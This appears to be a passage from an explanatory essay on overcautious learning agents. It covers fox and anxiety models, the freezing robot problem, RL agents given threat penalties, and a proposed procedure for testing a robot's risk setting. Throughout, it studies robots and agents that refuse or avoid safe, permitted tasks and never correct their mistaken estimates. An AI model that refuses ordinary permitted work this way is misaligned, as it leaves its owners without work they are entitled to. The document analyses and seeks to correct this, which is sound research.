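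Animals are not always overcautious in this way. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for alcohol or cocaine in one setting and then received shocks for pressing it in another. The shocks suppressed the behaviour, but it resumed when the rats returned to the first setting. A robot that learned not to rush through doorways after an accident in one building could similarly resume rushing in the building where it first learned to deliver parcels. Engineers should therefore test a learned precaution both where the robot had the accident and where it picked up the old habit.

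How a robot's memories of pain should be reset after a repair depends on what the repair changed. If a technician fits a new knee joint, the remembered pain for each task is too high, but the order of the tasks is probably still right. In Maass's model, pain is the load of the task multiplied by a factor that grows with wear. If the new joint halves that factor, pains of 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.3 and 0.15, and the first task still loads the joint twice as much as the second. Scaling the memories down preserves this ratio. Erasing them would set every remembered pain to zero, and the robot would go straight back to the task with the highest reward, however much it wears the new joint.

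A new joint does not change a dangerous stairwell either, so the robot should keep its memory of that danger. If the owner puts a gate across the stairs, the robot should lower its estimate of the risk while the gate is shut and return to the old estimate if it finds the gate open. Something like renewal is useful here, provided the robot ties its caution to the gate and not to incidental features of the building. Reinstatement is less useful to copy, because a bump in a corridor should not make the robot raise its estimate of the risk on the stairs again unless both harms could have the same cause, such as a failing brake.

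## Avoidance that prevents its own correction

A robot that avoids a place where it had an accident may be right to do so, but if it is wrong, staying away keeps it from finding out. The same is true of a robot that has never had an accident but started out overestimating the danger. The same self-censoring kept the timid mice wary of a harmless object.

Agents that underestimate a hazard tend to correct their mistake through experience. Suppose two robots enter a room only if they believe the chance of an accident per visit is below 0.01. One believes it is 0.002 when it is really 0.05, so it goes in, has an accident after about 20 visits on average, and raises its estimate. The other believes the chance is 0.05 when it is really 0.002. Because it never goes in, its estimate is still 0.05 a year later.

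A group of learning robots will therefore tend to end up with more overly cautious members than overly bold ones, even if it started with equal numbers of each. This doesn't justify making robots bolder, because the bold robot had to have an accident to be corrected, and if that accident was a fall down a staircase, the correction may have come too late to be useful.

### The fox and the burrows

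*Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2018) shows that some agents fall into this trap even when they learn as well as possible. The agent in the paper's model is a fox that comes across one burrow after another. If it digs, it finds either a rabbit, worth 1, or a badger, worth −1. If it walks on, it earns nothing and learns nothing.

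In a good place a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, and in a bad place three quarters do, so a dig is worth 0.5 on average in a good place and −0.5 in a bad one. The fox knows these figures and that the two kinds of place are equally common, but it doesn't know which kind it lives in. It has a 5% chance of dying from other causes at each step, so it gives later rewards less weight.

With these numbers, each badger triples the odds that the place is bad and each rabbit cuts them to a third, so the fox's estimate depends only on how many more badgers than rabbits it has found. After a single badger, the fox puts the chance of a bad place at 75%, and its next dig will lose 0.25 on average. The best policy is still to dig, because the place may turn out to be good, and the fox could then hunt there for the rest of its life. Once the fox has found two more badgers than rabbits, the chance of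 a bad place is 90%, and it never digs there again.

Meacham and Bergstrom calculated what a population of such foxes would believe after 20 burrows. In bad places, only 0.2% wrongly thought the place was probably good. In good places, 11.1% wrongly thought it was probably bad. The second figure is the chance that a fox ever finds two more badgers than rabbits where rabbits are three times as common, which is (1/3)², or one in nine. More than half of the foxes that made this second mistake found badgers in both of their first two burrows and never dug again.

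A more optimistic rule would free some of them but would do worse on average. Suppose a fox with two more badgers than rabbits carried on until the lead reached three. In a good place this would gain it about 7.0, and in a bad place it would lose about 0.91. The fox has only a one-in-ten chance of being in a good place, so the average result is

0.1 × 7.0 − 0.9 × 0.91 ≈ −0.12

The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers. When Meacham and Bergstrom varied how common badgers were, more foxes misjudged good places than bad ones in over 93% of the combinations. The share of trapped foxes grew when a badger did more harm relative to the benefit of a rabbit, and when foxes had a shorter expected future.

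In a second version, the fox can listen at the burrow before it decides. One burrow in five holds a badger, and the harm from meeting one now equals the value of 19 rabbits. Badgers are much louder than rabbits in a good place but only a little louder in a bad one, so the fox has to learn how reliably noise signals a badger. After 20 burrows, 8.8% of foxes in good places were too wary and 4.5% of those in bad places were too bold.

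Listening gives the fox some evidence even when it walks on, so it no longer stays wrong forever. But an unlucky run of noises can now also make it wary before it has met any badgers. A robot could likewise come to avoid a room because glare on the floor kept looking like a drop.

The fox example assumes that badgers hurt but never kill, and that a place never changes from good to bad. These assumptions limit how far designers can apply it to a robot that could fall and be damaged beyond repair, or to one that works where people move the furniture.

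### Distrusting one's own later choices

The foxes were wrong about the world, but an agent can also keep away from safe places because it underestimates its own ability to avoid danger later. In *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) propose that this happens in people with anxiety disorders. They start by noting that a danger is less of a threat now if one can avoid it later. For example, a person gains almost nothing by staying at home if they trust themselves to wait for the traffic lights, but has a reason to stay there if they expect to step into the road by mistake.

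Their model uses the rule Mahajan and Seymour describe for pessimism about future actions, but writes the weight on the best next action as *w* instead of 1 − β. At *w* = 1 the agent expects always to choose the best action later, and at *w* = 0 it expects always to choose the worst. The pessimistic expectation is false, because the agent actually picks the action it values most at every step.

Suppose a robot is considering a hall with a ledge at the far end. From any spot in the hall it can leave through a side door and earn 10, or move one step closer to the ledge. From the last spot, the next step takes it over the edge, for −10. Without discounting, the robot values each spot as follows:

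| Steps from going over | *w* = 1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −8.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | −6.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | −4.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.8 | −3.1 |

If the entrance is four steps from the drop and staying out is worth 0, the robot with *w* = 0.1 stays out, although it could enter and immediately collect 10 through the side door. It would stay out even if the entrance were six steps from the drop.

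Zorowitz and colleagues found the same spread in a simulated open field with one good square and one harmful one. With *w* = 1, every square except the harmful one had a positive value. As *w* fell, negative values spread outwards and the agent took wider detours. In the balloon task, a lower *w* made the agent cash out earlier, as anxious people do.

Those results fit many kinds of pessimism, but the model also predicts, more distinctively, that distrust of later choices should matter only when there are later choices to make. In an earlier predator game, more anxious people fled sooner from slow predators, which left time for further decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. This supports the model but is not conclusive, because slow predators also give people longer to worry. Zorowitz and colleagues add that false beliefs about how the world will respond could produce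 much the same behaviour.

For a robot, 1 − *w* is roughly the chance that it will take the worst possible action at the next step, and engineers can measure how often its controller fails. If the controller goes badly wrong once in 100,000 steps, the first spot in the table is worth 9.9998 and there is no reason to avoid the hall. Engineers have to measure the failure rate under the conditions in the hall, since brakes that work on dry concrete may fail on a wet floor.

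To correct this kind of avoidance, the robot needs evidence that it can stop. Watching the hall will not help, because the robot already has the ledge's location. Zorowitz and colleagues point out that even after *w* is corrected, an agent that has stored its pessimistic values may need a great many steps to relearn them. An engineer can avoid the delay by recalculating the values as soon as *w* changes.

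### A robot that never reaches its limit

In the earlier room example, entering brings a reward of 10 and damage brings a penalty of 1,000, so a robot that follows the *v*/*L* rule enters only if it believes the hazard is below 0.01. The robot might start with a belief of 0.05, held either loosely, as Beta(1,19), or firmly, as Beta(10,190). The two numbers in each Beta distribution are the counts of harmful and safe visits that the robot assumes at the start.

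After *n* safe observations the loose estimate is 1/(20 + *n*), which falls below 0.01 only when *n* is more than 80. The firm estimate is 10/(200 + *n*), and *n* has to be more than 800. The robot can't collect these observations by entering, because it won't enter. Let it look from the doorway instead, and let each look count as one safe observation. Looking takes time and battery, so suppose that it stops being worthwhile after 30 looks:

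| | Beta(1,19) | Beta(10,190) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Safe observations needed to enter | More than 80 | More than 800 |
| Estimate after 30 looks | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| Reward needed to enter after 30 looks | More than 20 | More than 43 |

The robot with the loose prior is now stuck at 0.02. The room may be safe, and every look has supported that, but the robot has stopped looking and still won't enter. A safe set stops growing in much the same way when its margins can't get any narrower.

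A larger reward can end the robot's avoidance. If the room's value rises from 10 to 25, its risk limit rises to 0.025 and the robot goes in. After 51 safe visits, its risk estimate drops below 0.01, so it will keep entering even if the value falls back to 10. The robot with the firm prior stays out at either value.

The example leaves out a good deal:

- Real looks are not interchangeable with visits, and the thirtieth from the same spot probably adds very little.
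- The cut-off at 30 is arbitrary.
- The hazard stays constant, and the robot uses only the average of its belief.
- The robot considers one visit at a time. Unlike the fox, it gives no weight to what a visit would teach it about later ones.

The last simplification matters most. The robot with an estimate of 0.02 could plan to keep entering until its first accident and then stop for good. At a reward of 10 per visit, this plan yields a net gain on average if the robot expects more than about 200 opportunities to enter. A robot that looked ahead could therefore escape the trap without any change in the reward. But by its own estimate, it would have about an 80% chance of an accident under this plan. An owner might accept that risk for scrapes that cost 1,000 to repair, but not for falls that damage the robot beyond repair.

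### Robots that freeze

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, calls a similar fault *exploration paralysis*. The robot stays in the area it has mapped, although its goal lies outside and its need to go there is growing. It keeps replanning and adjusting its position but never crosses into unmapped space. Howard's listed causes include uncertainty penalties that are too high relative to the value of information, planners that look only a few steps ahead, and bad memories that the robot applies to anything that looks unfamiliar.

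Howard suggests detecting the fault from several signs together: the robot almost never visits the edge of its map, it replans often without making progress, and its pressure to explore is rising. A single sign would be ambiguous, since a robot with nothing to do outside also stays away from the edge.

Howard's simulation shows a lasting "phobia" in an agent that can see its whole 10 × 10 map but can't tell which food is poisonous. After bad meals, the agent avoids the squares it associates with them. This is a different fault from exploration paralysis, and the simulation doesn't test that or its remedies. The detours add only two moves in one example (12 instead of 10) and one in the other, where the agent passes up food four moves away for food five moves away. These examples show that remembered harm can outweigh distance, but not how often robots get stuck.

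Roboticists have known of a related fault since at least 2010, when Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot in a crowd judges every way forward unsafe and so stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes this partly to the combined effect of cautious predictions. For example, a robot might face two people walking towards it in a corridor 3 metres wide, and allow for each of them to stray 0.8 metres to either side. Each danger zone is then 1.6 metres wide, so the two together can block the whole corridor.

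Predicting each person's path more accurately does not solve the problem, because people make room for one another. A robot that predicts their paths as if it weren't there will miss the gap they would have opened for it. *TASC* (2026) still gives this as the cause 16 years later.

The fault can also slow a robot without stopping it. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, cite earlier work in which performance had already worsened threefold at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while freezing began only at 0.55. They illustrate the cause with a worked example, not an experiment with people, in which a robot and a pedestrian reach a doorway from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both, but the robot expects the pedestrian to walk straight through without giving way, so it dodges unnecessarily.

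A planner with a fixed model of pedestrians isn't learning, so it does not censor its own training data in the strict sense. The danger arises when engineers improve the model using the robot's own records, which show people walking past a stationary machine and contain little evidence of how people would respond if it kept moving.

A robot that freezes less can collide more often. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) note in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that large collision penalties can teach a robot to freeze. They trained a simulated robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a space 3 metres square and tested it with up to 21. It froze much less than standard geometric planners and reached its goal in more than 99% of episodes, but it did so without a collision in only 86%. A designer who counted only the goals reached would miss the collisions.

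Choosing a better route may avoid part of this trade-off. In tests of *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot that followed the flow of pedestrians froze less often than the robots it was compared with, even when the pedestrians were replayed recordings that could not make room for it.

### Getting the robot back into the room

The designer can add a bonus for information to the room's reward. In the example, a bonus of 15 raises the reward from 10 to 25, and the robot enters. After 51 safe visits, it will enter without the bonus. If the true hazard is 0.001, the chance of an accident during those visits is only 5%. If it is 0.05, a robot that made all 51 visits regardless of accidents would have a 93% chance of at least one. The robot should therefore update its hazard estimate after each visit and stop entering if the estimate exceeds the limit. An accident on the first visit would raise the estimate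 to 0.039, above the limit of 0.025 that applies with the bonus.

Howard proposes a similar bonus, along with a penalty for standing still that grows until the robot moves. A growing penalty is riskier because it will eventually outweigh any finite danger. As a safeguard, Howard blocks the move if the predicted risk is above a threshold. But if that prediction uses the same inflated estimate that kept the robot out, the safeguard will keep it out again. If the designer relaxes the threshold, the penalty can push the robot into rooms that really are dangerous. The safeguard therefore needs evidence from another source, such as a separate sensor or a person.

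A supervisor with a tether or a stop button can make a visit less dangerous. If the supervisor prevents nine accidents in ten, the expected loss at an estimated accident probability of 0.02 drops from 20 to 2, and a room worth 10 becomes worth entering. The robot has to record each rescue as an accident, or it will learn that the room is safe when only the supervisor made it so. Supervision also takes a lot of time if the robot's prior is firm, since hundreds of visits may be necessary.

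Suppose ten robots with the loose prior each look 30 times into similar rooms and pool their results. The common estimate is then 1/320, or about 0.003, and all ten can enter. This works only if the rooms are similar and the looks don't all miss the same thing. Records of actual visits, like an expert's demonstrations, provide little information about the rooms that every robot refused.

Robots that share results also make the same mistake together. Suppose ten foxes in the same place take turns digging, share every result, and get through ten burrows in the time one fox took for one. Each result is now useful to all ten, so they should give up only when badgers lead by four. The chance of wrongly giving up in a good place falls from one in nine to one in 81, but when it happens, all ten foxes are trapped.

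Loosening the robot's prior over time does not by itself make the robot less pessimistic. If the designer halves both numbers in the robot's tally after 30 looks, from 1 and 49 to 0.5 and 24.5, the estimate is still 0.02. The robot now needs 26 more safe observations instead of 51, but it still has to make them.

Fading only the designer's original guess does change the estimate. If the 1 and 19 shrink to a quarter of their size and the 30 looks keep their full weight, the estimate is 0.25/35, or 0.007, and the robot enters. If the robot had also recorded one real accident, the estimate would be about 0.035 and the robot would stay out. The method therefore removes assumed danger faster than experienced danger. This makes sense if the designer deliberately made the first guess pessimistic, but the passing of time is no reason to discard a guess based on good data about similar rooms.

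### The parallel with exposure therapy

In exposure therapy, a therapist guides patients through situations they fear, without letting them escape or use habits that make them feel safe. Meacham and Bergstrom's model predicts that this should work, because a fox that had to keep digging in a good place would discover its mistake.

Brown, Price and Dombrovski (2023), in *Anxiety as a disorder of uncertainty*, go further and propose that the therapy works by repairing faulty decisions about when to explore. They point out that patients' avoidance declines before their other symptoms do, and that patients who avoid more at the start respond less well, even after accounting for symptom severity. Using drugs or brain stimulation to strengthen learning during sessions has not helped consistently. Similarly, raising a robot's learning rate does not help while the robot stays outside the door.

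Habits that make a patient feel safe resemble the supervisor's rescues, because both can be credited with a safe outcome. Brown and colleagues also write that exposure carries over less to other situations when it doesn't address the patient's core fear. Someone who cleans to protect their family from germs may gain little from leaving a break room dirty if the family never goes there. Similarly, if a robot avoids a hall because it predicts that its brakes may fail, it needs braking tests, and a hundred safe visits to a room without a ledge will not help.

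The therapy is only moderately effective in people, so a similar method might not work for agents. Another important difference is that a therapist usually knows the lift or the spider is harmless, whereas a robot's owner may be sending it into the room to find out whether the room is safe.

### When to leave avoidance alone

When good and bad places are equally common, nine out of ten foxes that stop digging do live among badgers, so making all of them dig again would do more harm than good. Similarly, a robot's refusal to enter a room is not in itself a fault. Before overriding it, the owner needs reason to think the refusal rests on too little evidence, such as a high estimate of danger that comes almost entirely from the prior.

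Avoidance is also reasonable when ending it would gain little. If the robot can fetch the same object from another room for a reward of 9, the doubtful room is worth only 1 more. The limit on the extra risk is then 0.001, and the robot with the loose prior would need more than 980 safe observations to reach that limit. A robot that will pass the room only a few more times also has little use for the information.

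Howard's example of a cat at the door of a strange room helps separate useful hesitation from paralysis. The cat is still learning about the room while it sniffs and listens, but it is stuck if it keeps circling the doorway without learning anything new, though it is hungry and knows there is food inside. By that standard, the robot was right to wait during its first 30 looks if it learned something from them. Waiting longer without a new source of evidence would not help it decide.

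A bonus for information is unsuitable where an accident would destroy the robot, because the robot could not use what it learned. The limit on risk to other people applies to exploratory visits too. If a robot estimates that it could knock someone down the stairs, it should stay out of the room until somebody has checked or cleared it, however long the robot has been avoiding it.

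## Testing an agent's risk setting

When a robot won't enter a room, the room may be dangerous, the robot's estimate of the danger may be wrong, its risk limit may be too strict, or it may have trouble with the doorway. Its owner has to test it to find out which. A robot test built like the elevated plus maze, an animal conflict test, would inherit that test's serious faults.

### The record of the animal tests

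If the common tests all measured one underlying level of caution, an animal that was bold in one should be bold in the others. *Non-motor Behavioral Alterations of PGC-1α-Deficient Mice* reports correlations between three of them in one group of mice. Time in the closed arms of the plus maze correlated at 0.39 with time in the dark half of a light-dark box. Time near the walls of the open field had almost no correlation with either (0.04 and 0.02).

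A single test may mostly measure an animal's passing state. In *Repeated behavioral testing and the use of summary measures reveal trait anxiety*, Varga, Pejtsik and colleagues (2025) gave rats and mice three tests, three times each. The light-dark box gave the most repeatable results and the plus maze the least. Averaging the repeats strengthened the correlations between tests, and an average across all three tests predicted behaviour under more unpleasant lighting with a correlation of up to 0.78. In the plus maze, no single session reliably distinguished rats reared alone from rats reared in groups, but the average of two sessions did.

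Repeated testing also changes the rat, because the maze is no longer new to it after the first visit. An engineer can avoid this problem by restoring a saved copy of the robot's software before each run.

Results also differ between laboratories. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which three laboratories tested the same strains of mice and tried to standardise equipment, procedures and housing. Time in the open arms of the plus maze still differed strongly between sites, and the effect of a mouse's strain on its arm entries depended on the site. In *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, three laboratories compared two strains. The same strain spent more time in the light in all three, but the size of the strain difference varied between laboratories for half of the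 measures. One laboratory found that the first strain reared up on its hind legs more than the second, one found that it did so less, and one found no difference.

*Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, a six-laboratory study, tested mice on an elevated zero maze, a ring-shaped version of the plus maze. How often the mice stretched forward to assess risk differed especially widely between laboratories, and two laboratories found opposite differences between strains. Risk assessment, the behaviour a robot designer may most want to copy, is therefore hard to measure consistently.

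The tests do not consistently detect drugs that work in patients. *Reliability of common mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* (2022) reviewed 814 studies of 25 anxiety-reducing drugs and found that only two of 17 common measures reliably detected the drugs' effects. For most drugs and measures, even the direction of the effect varied between studies. *The effect of SSRIs on unconditioned anxiety* (Heesbeen, van Kampen and colleagues, 2024) found better results for the plus maze. Across 105 articles, SSRIs, the usual first drug treatment for anxiety disorders, reduced anxiety-like behaviour on average. But the effect depended on whether the animals were already stressed, results varied widely, and journals had probably published too few negative findings. The plus maze may therefore respond to these drugs on average, but a single experiment with it remains weak evidence.

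Many of the tests also fail to separate caution from movement. Diazepam, a benzodiazepine, reduces anxiety at low doses and sedates at high ones, so a mouse may explore more because it is calmer or less because it is drowsy. Rosso, Herrera and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety*, examined 206 studies that gave mice similar doses and counted either squares crossed in an open field or head dips in a board with holes. Among the studies that stated what diazepam should do, 42 of 46 results showing increased activity came with a description of it as a standard anxiety-reducing drug, and 35 of 42 showing decreased activity came with a description of it as a standard sedative. None of the 206 papers mentioned that the effect had gone against expectations.

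Rosso and colleagues conclude that many researchers chose their hypothesis after seeing the result. They estimate the share at 80% for predictions about the open field test, or 72% if 30% of researchers left unwelcome results unpublished. Researchers usually included diazepam to check that the test worked, so explaining away a surprising result removed that check. Someone testing a robot could make the same mistake by calling a robot that stays near the door "cautious" if they wanted caution and "stuck" if they didn't.

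### Separating reward from punishment

*Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser, 2023) introduces a better task for people, modelled on the Geller-Seifter and Vogel tests. On each of 200 trials, a person chose between two symbols. The "conflict" symbol could produce a coin, an unpleasant sound that included a scream, both or neither. The "safe" symbol produced coins less often on average and never produced the sound. The chances of a coin from each symbol and of the sound from the conflict symbol drifted independently, and people had to learn them from experience.

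The model that fitted best keeps separate estimates of the chance of a coin and the chance of a scream for each symbol. It updates them with the simple learning rule introduced earlier, using one learning rate for coins and another for screams. It then scores each symbol as

score = *s*_*r* × (chance of a coin) − *s*_*p* × (chance of a scream)

where *s*_*r* and *s*_*p* are the person's sensitivities to reward and punishment. The larger the gap between the scores, the more often the person picks the symbol with the higher one.

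An invented example shows why the independent changes matter. Suppose the conflict symbol gives a coin with probability 0.7 and the safe one with probability 0.35. One person has sensitivities of 2 to reward and 1 to punishment, and another has 4 and 4.5:

| Chance of a scream | Person with 2 and 1 picks the conflict symbol | Person with 4 and 4.5 picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 21% |

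If the chance of a scream stayed at 0.2, the two people would look identical. Raising that chance reveals the difference, provided the chance of a coin stays the same.

Yamamori and colleagues ran the task online with 372 people and then with a new sample of 627, though their results section gives 369 and 629. They retested 57 people at least ten days later. When they simulated choices with known settings, the fitted values correlated with the true ones at 0.77 to 0.86. Shen and Dayan's model failed this check for risk aversion, but they had far less data on each mouse.

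Most measures were fairly stable on retesting, with reliabilities from 0.4 to 0.77. The exception was the learning rate for punishment, which correlated at −0.45 between the two sessions, so a single session is a poor measure of how quickly a person learns from harm. Screams were rarer than coins, which may have made this rate harder to estimate.

People who reported more anxiety during the task chose the conflict symbol less often and earned fewer coins. In the model, they gave punishment more weight relative to reward. The link appeared in both samples but was weak, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.15, so anxiety accounted for about 2% of the variation. People set the volume of the sound themselves. After an adjustment for how unpleasant they found it, anxiety still predicted avoidance, but the weight they gave punishment relative to reward was no longer a statistically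 significant explanation of the link. No link with clinical symptoms held up in both samples. In the published reviews of Yamamori and colleagues' paper, one reviewer suggested that the task may be better suited to studying momentary anxiety than mental illness.

Someone testing a robot can use this task's design without settling what it measures in people. The design needs additions, because people in the task couldn't look before choosing and the scream did them no lasting harm.

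### Learning agents in seven environments

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran conflict tests on artificial agents that learned with PPO in seven small grid worlds, in 1,375 runs. Each of seven "disorders" came from changing one setting. "Anxiety", for example, was a penalty for having threats in view, "depression" was a cost for moving forward, and "impulsivity" was a lower discount factor.

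The world closest to the robot's problem had two goals at equal distances. The rich one lay behind a corridor lined with lava, and the poor one, worth 0.15 times as much, stood in the open. Equal distances make it unlikely that an agent picks the poor goal just to save time or effort. As the penalty for seeing threats rose, agents abandoned the rich goal:

| Agent | Choice of the rich goal |
|---|---|
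| Standard agent | 0.73 |
| With extra inputs about its situation but no penalty | 0.53 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Penalty weight 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Penalty weight 0.3 | 0.00 |

The agents still reached a goal, so the penalty had not made them incompetent. Most of the avoidance disappeared when Prasad kept the penalty the same size but made it unrelated to the threats in view.

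The trend is clear, but the smallest penalty had no clear effect, because its range (0.43 ± 0.18) includes the 0.53 for agents without a penalty. The margins of error also match what all-or-nothing agents would produce. For example, if 13 of 30 agents always took the rich goal and the other 17 never did, the result would be 0.43 ± 0.18. A tester who examined a single trained agent could therefore have seen total avoidance or none at the same setting. Standard agents also chose the poor goal about a quarter of the time without any penalty for threats, so choosing it does not prove excessive caution.

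Removing the penalty did not reliably end the avoidance. After further training without it, five agents chose the rich goal at an average rate of 0.20, probably because one had recovered and four had not. Adding a reward for reaching the feared goal failed because agents that never went there never received it. An ordinary learning algorithm had produced the same self-censoring that kept the robot out of the harmless room. When Prasad instead penalised the safe route and gradually withdrew that penalty, the average rate rose to 0.93 across 15 agents and stayed high after the penalty was gone.

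Some of the tests could not have detected a change. In a three-dimensional version, standard agents already avoided the threat every time, so a penalty could not increase avoidance. In another world, which had moving obstacles, standard agents succeeded in only 30% of episodes, which makes any "symptom" there hard to interpret. Combining settings also confused the results. A high penalty for movement stopped agents from acting at all and so hid the effect of the threat penalty, much as sedation hides a change in a mouse's anxiety. Agents with the "mania" setting, which penalised them for being away from threats, died in 70% to 82% of episodes. Adding "impulsivity" reduced this to zero, but only because the agents became too short-sighted to pursue the dangerous goal, not because they became more careful.

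The clinical labels are therefore only loose analogies, and Prasad acknowledges that nobody has validated them against human or animal behaviour. "Anxiety" is a particularly poor fit, because an agent penalised for seeing a threat can reduce the penalty by looking away, whereas an anxious animal in Gray and McNaughton's theory looks harder. "Threat penalty" would work just as well for engineers.

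### A test procedure

The test below uses a mock-up room where a sensor reports "damage" with a probability the tester controls, so that the robot can make mistakes without breaking. Damage costs 50 instead of 1,000. This raises the hazard at which entering stops paying from 0.01 to 0.2 for a reward of 10, and lets the robot experience enough harm to learn within tens of visits. The tester does the following:

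1. Write down which result will count as which fault, and try the test on agents with known settings, including a reckless one and one that never enters. If the test can't tell them apart, it isn't ready.
2. Vary reward and hazard separately. With rewards of 5, 10 and 20 and hazards of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3, a robot that maximises its average reward should accept hazards up to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3 respectively. A robot with a fixed limit of 0.2 should accept up to 0.15 every time. The two behave identically at a reward of 10.
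3. Include trials without conflict. Some rooms should offer a reward and no hazard, and others a hazard and no reward.
4. Change the hazard without notice, upwards in some rooms and downwards in others.
5. Vary need, for example by running the same trials with a full and a nearly flat battery. Put a dummy in the corridor on some trials to check that a low battery does not make the robot accept more risk to people.
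6. Trigger one harmful event and repeat the trials. In one version the damage is real within the test, and in another it is a sensor error that an engineer then deletes from the robot's records.
7. Repeat everything with several separately trained copies, in more than one layout and preferably with testers at another site.

Unannounced changes matter because a long safe record can make a robot slow to respond to new danger. Suppose a robot in ordinary use stops when its estimated chance of harm per visit exceeds 0.01, and its prior is equivalent to one harmful and 19 safe visits. After 100 safe visits, its estimate is 0.008. If the true chance then jumps to 0.05, the first accident pushes the estimate over the limit and the robot stops. After 1,000 safe visits, its estimate is 0.001, and it will have about 12 accidents at the new rate before it stops. A test that began with a fresh robot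 would not reveal this delay.

Lowering the hazard tests whether the robot can escape self-censoring, in which avoiding a place keeps it from learning that the place has become safer. Before counting continued avoidance as a failure, the tester should make sure that the robot can detect the change by looking, receiving reports from elsewhere or occasionally trying again.

### What to record

Five measurements cover most of what a designer needs. The first is the number of violations during training. The second is reward forgone, the difference between what the robot earned and what a robot that knew the true hazards and obeyed the same limit would have earned. The tester should also record the time to first entry, the number of looks before it, and the number of trials the robot needs to return to normal after a false alarm.

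An engineer can often record a robot's own hazard estimate before each choice, which no one can do with a mouse. If the robot refuses a room with a true hazard of 0.05 because it estimates 0.4, the estimate needs correcting. If it estimates 0.05 and still refuses, the cause is probably the limit or the weight on bad outcomes. Policies trained like Prasad's may contain no explicit estimate, in which case the tester has to infer one from the robot's choices, as Yamamori and colleagues did.

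| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Stays out even when there is a reward and no hazard | Navigation, movement cost or the reward itself, rather than caution |
| Enters hazardous rooms that offer nothing | Too large a bonus for exploring, or a missing harm signal |
| Many violations in training, few afterwards | A penalty that rises only after harm |
| Late or no entry, few looks, high reward forgone | A pessimistic prior that the robot never tests |
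| Many looks, no entry and an unchanged estimate | Looks that carry no information, or too firm a prior |
| Many looks at rooms it would enter anyway | No value placed on time, or a bonus for information that cannot change the decision |
| Keeps entering long after the hazard rises | Too much weight on old safe visits |
| Accepts more risk to the dummy when the battery is low | Need affects the limit or the estimate of harm to people |
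| Avoids the room after an engineer deletes a false alarm | The policy has kept what the record no longer contains |

A robot may stay out of a room because it overestimates the danger or because it is too averse to risk. To tell these faults apart, the tester needs supervised visits to a room with a real but acceptable hazard.

### How many trials a rare hazard needs

The mock-up uses frequent, harmless "damage", so it tests how the robot decides. It can't show that real accidents are rare enough. For that, the tester needs many entries under real conditions.

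If each entry has an independent accident probability *p*, the chance of *n* entries without an accident is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 30 clean entries, the hazard could still plausibly be as high as one in ten. Stricter limits need far more:

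| Hazard to rule out | Clean entries needed | Time at 20 entries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | About 4 years |

The last row uses the earlier example of a ceiling for injuring a bystander. Ten identical robots could finish the testing in about five months if they share the same software and work in similar buildings.

A robot that only just meets its limit, with a true hazard of 0.001, has a 5% chance of passing such a test by completing 2,995 entries without an accident. A robot with a true hazard of 0.0001 has a 74% chance. The test can continue after one accident, but the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester then needs about 4,700 entries in total to rule out 0.001.

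The test must count entries rather than opportunities, because a robot that never goes in will never have an accident there. If it refuses 2,900 of 3,000 opportunities and enters safely 100 times, the bound is 0.001 per opportunity but 0.03 per entry. An owner who later loosens the threshold will be relying on the bound per entry. The robot's software should also stay fixed during the count, since further learning could change the hazard. A bound from 3,000 entries on a dry floor does not apply to a wet one.

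Testers can save time by staging the dangerous case. Suppose only one room in 100 has an open stairwell, and stairwells are the only serious danger. The tester can send a tethered robot into stairwell rooms 300 times instead of waiting for stairwells to turn up in 30,000 ordinary entries. If the robot never goes over the edge, the bound is 0.01 per stairwell room, or 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per room overall. The tester has to count every catch by the tether as a fall. The overall bound doesn't hold if stairwells are more common than one in 100 or if the robot can come to serious harm in a way that nobody staged.
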